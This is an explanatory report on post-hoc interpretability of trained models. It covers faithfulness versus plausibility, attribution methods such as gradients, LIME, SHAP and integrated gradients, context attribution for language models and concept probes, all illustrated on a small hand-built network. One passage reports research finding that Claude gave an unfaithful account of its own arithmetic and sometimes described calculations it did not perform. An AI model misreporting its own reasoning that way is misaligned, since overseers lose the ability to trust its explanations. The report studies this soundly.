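# Post-hoc interpretability of trained models: attribution, concepts, output prediction and training history

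## What post-hoc interpretability is and the four questions it asks

Post-hoc interpretability is the effort to get information about a trained machine-learning model that its developers did not design to be explainable. It is needed because developers choose a modern model's training procedure and data, but the procedure then sets the model's parameters, often billions of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A bank that scores loan applications with a neural network can inspect every parameter and rerun the network as often as it likes, and still be unable to tell an applicant why their score was low.

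Researchers who study trained models have four aims. Some want to know which parts of an input an output depended on, or what the model represents internally. Others try to predict the model's output on inputs nobody has tried, or study how training produced the model.

### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a collection of small computing units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). The result is the unit's activation. The simplest of these non-linear functions, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. It is written max(0, z), where z is the sum.

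Units are arranged in layers. The input features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table, come first. Hidden layers take these in and pass their activations on, and the last layer gives the output.

A network small enough to check by hand has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each either 0 or 1. It has two hidden units, h1 and h2, and one output, f:

```
h1 = max(0, 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 3)
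h2 = x3
f  = h1 + 0·h2
```

The first hidden unit, h1, has weights of 2 on x1 and x2 and a bias of −3. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 4 − 3 = 1, so h1 is 1. When only one is 1, the sum is −1, and when both are 0, it is −3; the ReLU turns both sums into 0. The second hidden unit, h2, copies x3. The output f is h1 plus zero times h2, so x3 has no effect on it. The network therefore computes "x1 and x2", with f equal to 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

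A person chose the weights in this example. Jurafsky and Martin do the same for the logical AND, with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1, and point out that infinitely many other settings would work. In a real network, training sets the weights. A program runs the network on some examples, measures the error as a single number, the loss, and computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with more examples. After the developers stop training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input. That fixed set of weights is the trained model.

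Once a model is trained, researchers can take the gradient with respect to the inputs instead of the weights to measure how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. Many post-hoc methods start from this gradient. The idea, as Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues explain in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), is that an input matters if a small change in it causes a big change in the output.

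Language models have the same basic parts on a far larger scale, and their output is a probability for each possible next word.

### Broad and narrow definitions

The vocabulary for explaining such models is less settled than the vocabulary for building them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for calling models interpretable without defining the word, and sorted its possible meanings into two groups, transparency and post-hoc interpretability. Transparency concerns the question "how does the model work?" A model may be transparent because a person could step through the whole calculation, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because mathematicians can prove things about its training, such as that it always reaches the same solution. Post-hoc interpretability concerns a looser question, "what else can the model tell me?" Lipton's examples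 include verbal explanations, pictures of what a network has learned, maps of the pixels to which an output is most sensitive, and comparisons with similar cases (the model classes this tumour as malignant because it resembles these other tumours).

Lipton concedes that such interpretations often do not show precisely how a model works, but they may still be useful. People's explanations of their own decisions may be no better, since people could decide by one process and explain by another.

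This definition is broad, as one of Lipton's examples shows. Krening and colleagues worked with a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and reward which actions to take. They used explanations from human players to train a second model to turn the program's internal state into a sentence about its strategy. Lipton counts these sentences as post-hoc interpretation but warns that they may not describe the program's decisions faithfully, however plausible they look. The second model's training did not reward it for matching how the program chose its actions.

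Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, define a post-hoc method as one that takes a trained model, leaves it unchanged, and extracts information about the relationships the model has learned. They judge the result by two standards. Descriptive accuracy is the degree to which the method objectively captures those relationships. Relevancy is whether the result gives a particular audience insight into its problem. A rationale that merely imitates human explanations would score poorly on descriptive accuracy, even if the audience liked it.

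Their definition of interpretable machine learning also includes knowledge about the world that a model has picked up from data. One of their examples concerns macaque monkeys. Neuroscientists recorded brain cells in the visual area V4 while the animals looked at images, trained networks to predict the responses, and then searched for the image patterns that produced the highest predicted response. They fitted 18 different models and looked for a pattern that held up across all of them, since a pattern that changed with the choice of model would probably be little evidence about the cell. The neuroscientists were using the networks to study the cell, so they filtered out the quirks of individual networks. Someone who had to vouch for one of those networks would want to know its quirks.

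Knowledge about a model and knowledge about the world can even point in opposite directions. Murdoch and colleagues retell the case of a model, fitted to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, that had learned to assign a lower risk of death to patients with asthma. Hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, and the treatment had worked. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" was a true statement about the model, and a dangerous guide to who needs a hospital bed. (The researchers noticed because they had chosen a type of model that is easy to read.)

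Post-hoc interpretability in the narrower sense, used from here on, covers only information about how the trained model computes its outputs. This excludes findings about brain cells. It also excludes verbal rationales, scores for input features and findings about activations, unless there is some evidence that they match the model's computation. Researchers disagree about whether a correct forecast of the model's outputs meets this condition.

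This sense also includes work that Lipton might have classed as transparency, though Lipton did not regard the division as absolute. Davies and Khakzar (2024) write in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that "interpretation" and "explanation" mostly meant scores for input features until large pre-trained models arrived, and now more often refer to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the representations and algorithms inside a network. They keep "post-hoc" for the older work on explaining particular outputs. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to both, placing the older work at a behavioural level and mechanistic interpretability at an internal level. This broader usage seems more practical, because a researcher who examines the inside of a finished language model is asking how it works, but only after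 training and on a model that nobody designed to be interpretable.

The practice is older than any of these labels. Barez and colleagues trace it to 1986, when Hinton showed that units in a trained network could encode interpretable features. In 1991, Elman followed the hidden units of a network as it processed a sentence word by word.

### One output or the whole model

A doctor diagnosing a single patient wants different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race. Murdoch and colleagues call the doctor's kind of interpretation prediction-level and the engineer's dataset-level. Other writers call them local and global.

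A local explanation can be correct for one input and still mislead about the network as a whole. When all three inputs to the small network are 0, the output is 0, and switching on x1 alone leaves it at 0. "x1 makes no difference" is therefore true for that input but false for the network, because x1 decides the output once x2 is on. A saliency map marks the pixels whose change would most influence an image classifier's output, and Lipton similarly warns that moving one pixel may make the map look very different.

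A model with three binary inputs has only eight cases, so a person can combine eight local explanations into a global one. An image classifier has too many possible inputs for this. Murdoch and colleagues note that prediction-level explanations often fail to give a general picture when people cannot examine enough of them.

### Faithful and convincing explanations

Suppose someone explains the small network's output on the input (1, 1, 1) by saying that all three inputs were on. This explanation is wrong about x3, but it fits the input and the output, so a reader who saw only those would have no reason to doubt it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, should be kept separate from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process.

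Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows the gap in a real system. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, traced what happened inside the model as it added 36 and 59. One path computed a rough approximation of the sum while a parallel path determined the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1 and mentioned neither path. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. Anthropic also says its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so the result does not strictly rule out a carrying step in the untraced part.

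Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation describes the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Lipton had made a related point about people, noting that colleges have attributed admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when the real factor was race or gender.

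If plausibility and faithfulness differ, asking people to rate explanations cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

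So the test has to involve the model, and the explanation has to be able to fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this standard to systems that put a model's activations into words. "The model is deciding to soften bad news" is a highly plausible description of an activation, but it may be false. The paper also cites a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues that some methods give the same explanations after the model's weights are replaced with random ones, which means those explanations cannot be about anything the model has learned.

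The small network is easy to test. Setting x3 to 0 does not change its output on (1, 1, 1). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that for large models, researchers have to measure faithfulness by proxies, and different proxies rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use by 2020. The first is that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way. The second is that a model reasons similarly whenever it gives similar outputs on similar inputs. The third is that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. Even the small network violates the third assumption, since x1's contribution depends on whether x2 is on.

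Post-hoc methods also tend to explain a model through an approximation of it, which *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* treats as their shared weakness. A method may fit a simpler surrogate model around one input, or rewrite activations with a second network that reproduces them only approximately. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any interpretation to lose some information because it approximates the reasoning process. They prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, perhaps high for one task or region of inputs and low for another. Anthropic's examples fit that view. When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, researchers found internal features for the intermediate step described in its written reasoning. When it had to give the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of.

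### The four questions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) lists three things that post-hoc methods try to compute from an already trained model: attributions of an output to the input, to concepts, and to the training data. This report treats the third as part of a broader question about the model's training history, and adds a fourth question about predicting the model's outputs.

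**Which inputs mattered?** Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. On the input (1, 1, 1), x3 should presumably get a score of zero. Dividing the credit between x1 and x2 is harder, because removing either one drops the output from 1 to 0, so each seems to deserve all the credit. Removing a feature also requires a baseline, which is a reference input that represents the feature's absence. Zero is the obvious choice here, but it is much less obvious for a pixel, where zero may just mean black.

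**What does the model represent?** Researchers look for concepts, meaning properties that people recognise and try to match to something inside the model. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts with no natural human description, but note that most research keeps to ones people can readily understand. In the small network, h1 represents "x1 and x2 are both on", and h2 represents x3. A probe, meaning a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations, could recover x3 from the hidden units without error, even though the output does not depend on x3. Finding a concept in a model therefore does not show that the model uses it.

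**What will the model output?** Someone who knows that the output is 1 exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1 can predict all eight cases without knowing about h1 or h2. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if people who have read it get better at predicting the model's answers to similar inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition requires a match with the model's reasoning process, which the rule about x1 and x2 doesn't describe. The difference hardly matters for a network this small, because the rule covers every input. No one can list every input to a language model, so an observer's record of good predictions can't cover them all.

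**How did training produce it?** The other questions take the weights as given. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast "why did a model do X on Y input" with "why did the model develop this behavior?" They hold that a science of AI has to answer the second, since a finished model is a snapshot of a process. Suppose training had produced the small network, which contains h2 even though the output ignores it. Perhaps x3 was useful early on and later training pushed its weight down to 0, or perhaps the weight started at 0 and nothing in the data caused training to move it. The three equations would be the same in both cases, so we couldn't tell from them which had happened.

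Researchers need evidence from outside the finished weights to tell such histories apart. They can compare checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, or train again under changed conditions. They can also use data attribution, which scores each training example's effect on an output. Barez and colleagues remark that these methods trace a behaviour to the training data without examining the internal computation. Therefore, h1 would not appear even in a complete list of the examples from which the small network learned its rule.

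## The case for feature attribution, which traces an output to its inputs

An applicant who gets a low loan score wants to know why. Feature attribution gives them a number for how much each of their answers, such as their income or years at the same address, contributed to the score, and they can check those numbers against what they know of their own life. They would have little use for a rule covering every possible applicant and no use for a list of the network's hidden units.

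*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the same case with the example of a doctor. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can use their own knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction. This works only if the reader can understand the inputs. A text classifier may take in long lists of numbers that stand for words, so Ribeiro and colleagues score the words instead. In images, they score patches of similar, neighbouring pixels.

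Explanations of single outputs can also expose a bad model that scores well on test data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. The explanations showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". On web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A second classifier, trained on cleaned-up posts, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). When people with no background in machine learning saw explanations from both side by side, they were good at picking the second as the better classifier, even though the first had higher test accuracy.

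In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which patches of each photo had contributed to the prediction, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. Seeing the same ten photos again may explain some of that change, but probably not most of it.

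It is less clear what the numbers should be, as the problem of dividing the credit between x1 and x2 showed. Researchers could compare methods by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output falls, but Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that the edited image may be unlike anything the network was trained on, so the fall may have little to do with the pixels' importance. They couldn't find an empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or an unnatural input, so they wrote down axioms that a fair division of credit must satisfy and looked for methods that satisfy them.

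### Gradients and occlusion

The simplest method uses the gradient of the output with respect to each input feature:

```
score of feature i = ∂f/∂xi, measured at the input x
```

In a linear model, the weights show how much each feature matters. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate it near one image by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Their saliency map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, using the largest value across the colour channels, and requires only one backward pass. They added a step to outline objects from these maps and entered a competition to locate objects in photos, where their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network was trained only on image labels, not object locations, so the maps must have contained information about where the objects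 were.

For the small network at (1, 1, 1), the sum inside h1 is 1, which is above zero, so the ReLU lets small changes through. Raising x1 by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02. The scores are (2, 2, 0).

The gradient measures the effect of a slight change to the input, not of removing a feature, so it can miss a feature's contribution where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only input and setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

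Occlusion removes a feature outright and records the drop:

```
score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to its baseline)
```

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photos, treating the covered part as absent, and observed how the classifier's output changed. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the most probable label became "tennis ball".

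For the small network, with a baseline of (0, 0, 0), occlusion gives scores of (1, 1, 0). They add up to 2 although the output is only 1, because occlusion counts the joint effect of x1 and x2 twice. Occlusion can also leave an effect out. If the network computed "x1 or x2", removing either one alone would leave the output at 1, so both would score 0.

### LIME fits a simple model around one input

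Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), removes many features at once, in many combinations. It starts by listing the parts of the input that a person would recognise, such as its words. It then makes thousands of copies with random parts missing, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which parts were present. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores. In symbols:

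```
explanation = the g that minimises  L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)
L(f, g, π)  = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²
π(z)        = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)
```

Here f is the original model, g is the linear surrogate, z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which parts z kept. The weight π is larger for copies closer to the original input, where D is the distance from that input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Ω penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of words or patches in the explanation. An absent word is deleted, and an absent image patch is greyed out.

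LIME doesn't use a model's internals, so it works on any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on classifiers they had trained to use at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. They also note that LIME cannot explain some behavior. For example, a model that labels sepia photos "retro" is responding to the tint of the whole picture, which no set of patches can show.

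The user chooses the width σ, and the small network shows how much this choice can affect the scores. If D is the straight-line distance, each removed feature multiplies a copy's weight by q = exp(−1/σ²). Fitting a linear model with a constant term to all eight on/off combinations gives x1 and x2 a coefficient of 1/(1 + q) each, and x3 a coefficient of 0. When σ is very small, q is close to 0 and the scores approach (1, 1, 0), the same as occlusion. When σ is very large, q is close to 1 and the scores approach (0.5, 0.5, 0). The fitted model's prediction at (1, 1, 1) then approaches 0.75, although the network's output there is 1.

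### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of one form: a constant plus a score for every feature that is present. They then asked which scores of this form are fair, and proposed three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the constant and the scores add up to the model's output.
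- **Missingness:** a feature that is missing from the input scores zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score does not fall.

They proved that only one set of scores has all three properties. These are the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players:

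```
φi = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S with i added) − v(S)]
```

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. There are n features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Put more simply, the formula gives the average change in the output when feature i is switched on, taken over every possible order of switching the features on one at a time.

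The small network's three inputs can be turned on in six orders. In three of them, x1 comes before x2 and adds nothing, because x2 is still off. In the other three, x1 comes after x2 and adds 1, so its average contribution is 0.5. The same holds for x2, and x3 never adds anything, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0).

This calculation set absent features to zero. Lundberg and Lee's own version, SHAP, treats them as unknown, so v(S) is the average output over the inputs that share the known values. If each of the three inputs is on half the time, independently of the others, the small network's average output is 0.25. The scores are then (0.375, 0.375, 0), which sum to 0.75, the difference between the average output and the output of 1 being explained.

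Correlated features make a bigger difference. The network ignores x3, but suppose x3 always equals x1 in the data. Knowing x3 then means knowing x1, which gives information about the output, so SHAP's definition gives x3 a score of about 0.17, the same as x1, while x2 gets 0.42. That score may be useful for finding which facts were informative about the output, but it is wrong as a measure of what the network used. The alternative is to fill in absent features from reference data without regard to the known ones. This keeps x3's score at zero, but it runs the network on combinations that never occur, such as x1 on and x3 off. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

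Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating the model on every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values by running LIME's regression with different weights. Subsets with very few or very many features get the most weight. The empty and full subsets get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. On the small network, this regression gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

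They also tested whether people find the division fair. One group of 52 read about three men whose joint winnings depended on the best score among them. The first man got five questions right, the second four and the third none, so they won $5. Shapley values divide this into $3, $2 and nothing. People's divisions of the money, and of a sickness score between two symptoms, agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the rival methods. The participants knew exactly how the winnings worked, so this is decent evidence that the axioms capture what people mean by a fair share, but it isn't evidence about how large networks compute anything.

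### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to keep the speed of gradients and avoid the flat regions. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradients along the way:

```
IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂F/∂xi at the point x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1
```

F is the network's output, and α is how far along the line the point is. In practice, a program averages the gradients over 20 to 300 steps along the line. A feature is "absent" when it equals its baseline value, but all the features move away from the baseline together, in small steps.

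For the small network, all three inputs equal α at each point on the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The sum inside h1 is 4α − 3, which is negative until α reaches 0.75. The gradient for x1 is therefore zero until that point and 2 for the last quarter of the line. Its average is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the scores are again (0.5, 0.5, 0).

The case for this method rests on the axioms it satisfies. *Sensitivity* requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. It also requires that a feature the function does not depend on gets zero. The plain gradient fails the first requirement, as the flat function above shows. *Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this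 gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from credit records, where people care about the amount and not just the ranking.

*Implementation invariance* requires two networks with the same output on every input to get the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that credit for an output does not depend on implementation details, and that training could arrive at different weights for the same function by chance. Two earlier methods that pass scores backwards layer by layer, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate this axiom. But the axiom assumes that models with the same outputs reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg questioned. Scores that satisfy it are the same whether or not the small network contains h2.

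Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. But the formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline, even if the network relies on it.

Researchers have used the method to find faults in models. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, such as a protein, several atoms got identical scores despite having different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

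### Three answers for one input

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total | What happens to a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | It changes very slightly |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | It goes to the baseline while the others stay |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | It goes to the baseline in every combination with the others |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | It moves from the baseline together with the others |

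So the importance of x1 is 2, 1 or 0.5, all correct, depending on how importance is defined. The output rises twice as fast as x1 near this input, it would fall by 1 without x1, and x1's fair share of it is 0.5.

The last two rows each add up to the output, for related reasons. If we switch the features on one at a time, in any order, the changes in the output add up to the total change from f(0, 0, 0) = 0 to f(1, 1, 1) = 1, and averaging over orders preserves that total. The small changes in the output along the straight line also add up to the total change.

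The axioms explain why the two methods agree on the individual scores as well. The network's output doesn't depend on x3, so x3 gets 0. Swapping x1 and x2 never changes the output, so they must get equal scores. The total has to be 1, so the only possible scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0).

With less symmetry, the two methods can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3 with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half. They prove that integrated gradients is the only method based on a single path that treats symmetric inputs equally, but acknowledge that averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, can satisfy the same axioms. They write that preferring one result over the other seems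 "somewhat subjective".

### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular attribution methods each fit a linear model to the original model near one input. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they use (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure the error of the fit (the loss). The loss compares either the two models' outputs or their gradients.

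| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random changes | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies) | Larger random changes | Gradients |
| C-LIME (LIME with random noise) | Larger random changes | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | The input scaled by factors just below 1 | Gradients |
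| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random sets of features, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random sets of features, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

The gradient's score of 2 is the slope of the small network right beside (1, 1, 1), and the 0.5 from integrated gradients is the average slope over a much longer stretch. Han and colleagues advise matching the neighbourhood to the data, and they regard methods based on continuous changes as invalid for inputs that are always zero or one. The small network only receives such inputs, so the score of 2 describes a change, such as from 1 to 1.01, that never occurs.

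Han and colleagues also proved that an explanation which fits the original model well in one neighbourhood must fit it badly in some other, unless that model is as simple as the surrogate. They showed the practical effect with a network that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 test cases, they disturbed the features that each method ranked as least important, expecting the network's output to change little if the method was good. The best methods differed depending on how they disturbed the features. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when they set the features to zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise.

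This is one reason attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey also discuss a proof that no method can have every property one might want. They conclude that authors should report the baseline and other assumptions along with the scores, which seems right and doesn't undermine the basic case for attribution. An applicant who asks "what if my income had been average?" has chosen a baseline, and an attribution that uses it can answer the question.

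### Attribution for language models

For a language model, the features are usually tokens (words or pieces of words), sentences, or whole passages that a search system has placed in the prompt. Researchers hold the model's response fixed and measure how its probability changes as they change the prompt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes token versions of all the methods above, as well as scores for pairs of tokens and for longer spans. A fact-checking model, for example, may need to match a name in a claim with the same name in the evidence, and separate scores for the two mentions cannot show that link.

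The most common approach is leave-one-out, also called occlusion, which deletes one token or passage and measures how much less probable the response becomes. It needs a separate run of the model for every piece of the prompt, which takes a lot of compute when the prompt contains long documents. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of runs. They let each token vary continuously from fully present to fully removed, and use gradients in random directions to estimate the effect of removing each one completely. If the model responds smoothly enough to these changes, the number of runs is guaranteed to depend only on the accuracy required, not on the length of the prompt. They tested the smoothness condition on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and it appeared to hold, but they caution that it may fail for other ways of varying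 the tokens between present and removed.

Other methods need less computation but have no guarantee. ContextCite works much like LIME, removing random sets of passages and fitting a sparse linear surrogate. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out. Some models are available only through a company's interface, which may not give the probabilities these methods need. For such models, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to remove sentences and score how much the generated text degrades.

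Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four of these methods on question answering. They measured the model's accuracy with only the passages each method ranked highest, then with only the remaining passages, and compared both results with the accuracy gained from having the full context. On Llama 3 8B, the top passage from TracLLM, a method for long prompts, recovered 50% of that gain on its own, and removing it lost 75%. For ContextCite, both figures were 38%. TokenShapley's top passage recovered 46%, but removing it lost only 6%, presumably because other passages contained the same information.

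Trinh and colleagues then trained the model further on documents containing the relevant knowledge and repeated the attribution. The rankings from all four methods changed a great deal. Agreement between the rankings before and after was 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. Their example is a page of software documentation that correctly says a command works in one version. If the model has already learned this, deleting the page changes nothing and the page scores near zero, so a user might discard evidence that would let them verify the answer.

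But a near-zero score is arguably correct in that case, because leave-one-out measures how much removing the page changes the model's answer, and here the answer would have been the same. The user, though, wants to know which passage supports the answer, and that depends only on the passage and the answer, whichever model wrote it.

A passage may score low because it is irrelevant or because the model already knows what it contains, and the score alone does not show which. Trinh and colleagues built a set of 1,987 cybersecurity questions to test whether the methods could help distinguish these cases. Each question came with three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents the researchers had held back. They used each method's scores to guess whether the model had already learned a passage's content, a guess that would be right 50% of the time by chance. They concluded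 that none of the four methods could reliably tell the two kinds of passage apart.

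## The case for concept-based methods, which ask what a model represents

An attribution score describes how one output depended on its inputs, so it leaves out anything the model has learned but did not use for that output. Trinh and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to use the scores to tell whether a language model had already learned a passage. Concept-based methods instead describe the model's activations in terms of properties that people recognise, such as stripes or a threat of checkmate.

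Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, argue that explanations shouldn't be given in pixels, because people don't think in pixels. A doctor who grades photos of retinas looks for small bulges in the blood vessels and scars from laser treatment, neither of which corresponds to a single pixel. Kim and colleagues also give the example of two saliency maps for photos of cats, one with brighter ears than the other. Neither map shows how important ears are to the class "cat" in general, and a person can't use the method to test that directly.

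Looking for concepts can also help show whether interpretability can succeed at all. If the representations inside strong networks had nothing in common with human concepts, people might not be able to understand even a perfectly faithful explanation. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, therefore treat the search for human concepts as a first step, since a deeper investigation may succeed if the concepts are there but probably won't otherwise.

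### Three claims about one concept

"The model represents stripes" can mean that someone can read stripes out of the activations, that stripes contribute to the output, or that a researcher was right to label some part of the network "stripes". Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Even in the small network, a probe can read x3 from h2 although the output ignores it. The unit h1 does contribute to the output, but labeling it "x1 is on" would be wrong, because h1 stays at zero when x1 is on and x2 is off. A collection of inputs that activate h1 would still seem to confirm the label, because x1 is on in all of them.

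### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a concept can be read from a layer's activations. The researcher collects inputs for which the concept's value is known, runs the model on them and records the activations. They then fit one weight per activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the concept's value. The model's own weights don't change.

```
g(z) = w·z + b           if the concept is a quantity
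g(z) = σ(w·z + b)        if it is a yes-or-no concept, with σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))
```

Here z is the list of activations, w is the probe's weights, b is the constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researcher then tries the probe on new inputs. For a quantity, the usual score is

```
r² = 1 − Σ (c − g(z))² / Σ (c − c̄)²
```

where c is the concept's true value for each input and c̄ is its average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

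McGrath and colleagues deliberately use simple probes, because a more powerful probe might compute the concept itself instead of detecting it in the network. They also point out that a layer cannot contain information that was absent from the input, though it can put that information into a form that a simple probe can use. A probe trained directly on the input is therefore a good comparison.

In the small network, the hidden layer makes one concept easier to read and loses some of the information about another. If each input is on half the time, independently of the others, and "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the best linear probe for "x1 and x2 are both on" has an r² of 2/3 on the inputs and 1 on the hidden units. For "x1 is on", r² falls from 1 on the inputs to 1/3 on the hidden units, because h1 is zero both when x1 is off and when x1 is on by itself.

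Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract grammatical categories, the roles of words in a sentence, or a sentence's length from a layer's activations. Much of this work used networks trained on human language, so it is perhaps not very surprising that they would pick up some of its grammar.

### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

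AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself without seeing any human games, is a harder test. It plays better than any person when it combines its neural network with a search through possible moves. McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied the network without the search. The network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end, called the value. It has 20 layers between input and output, with 16,384 activations each.

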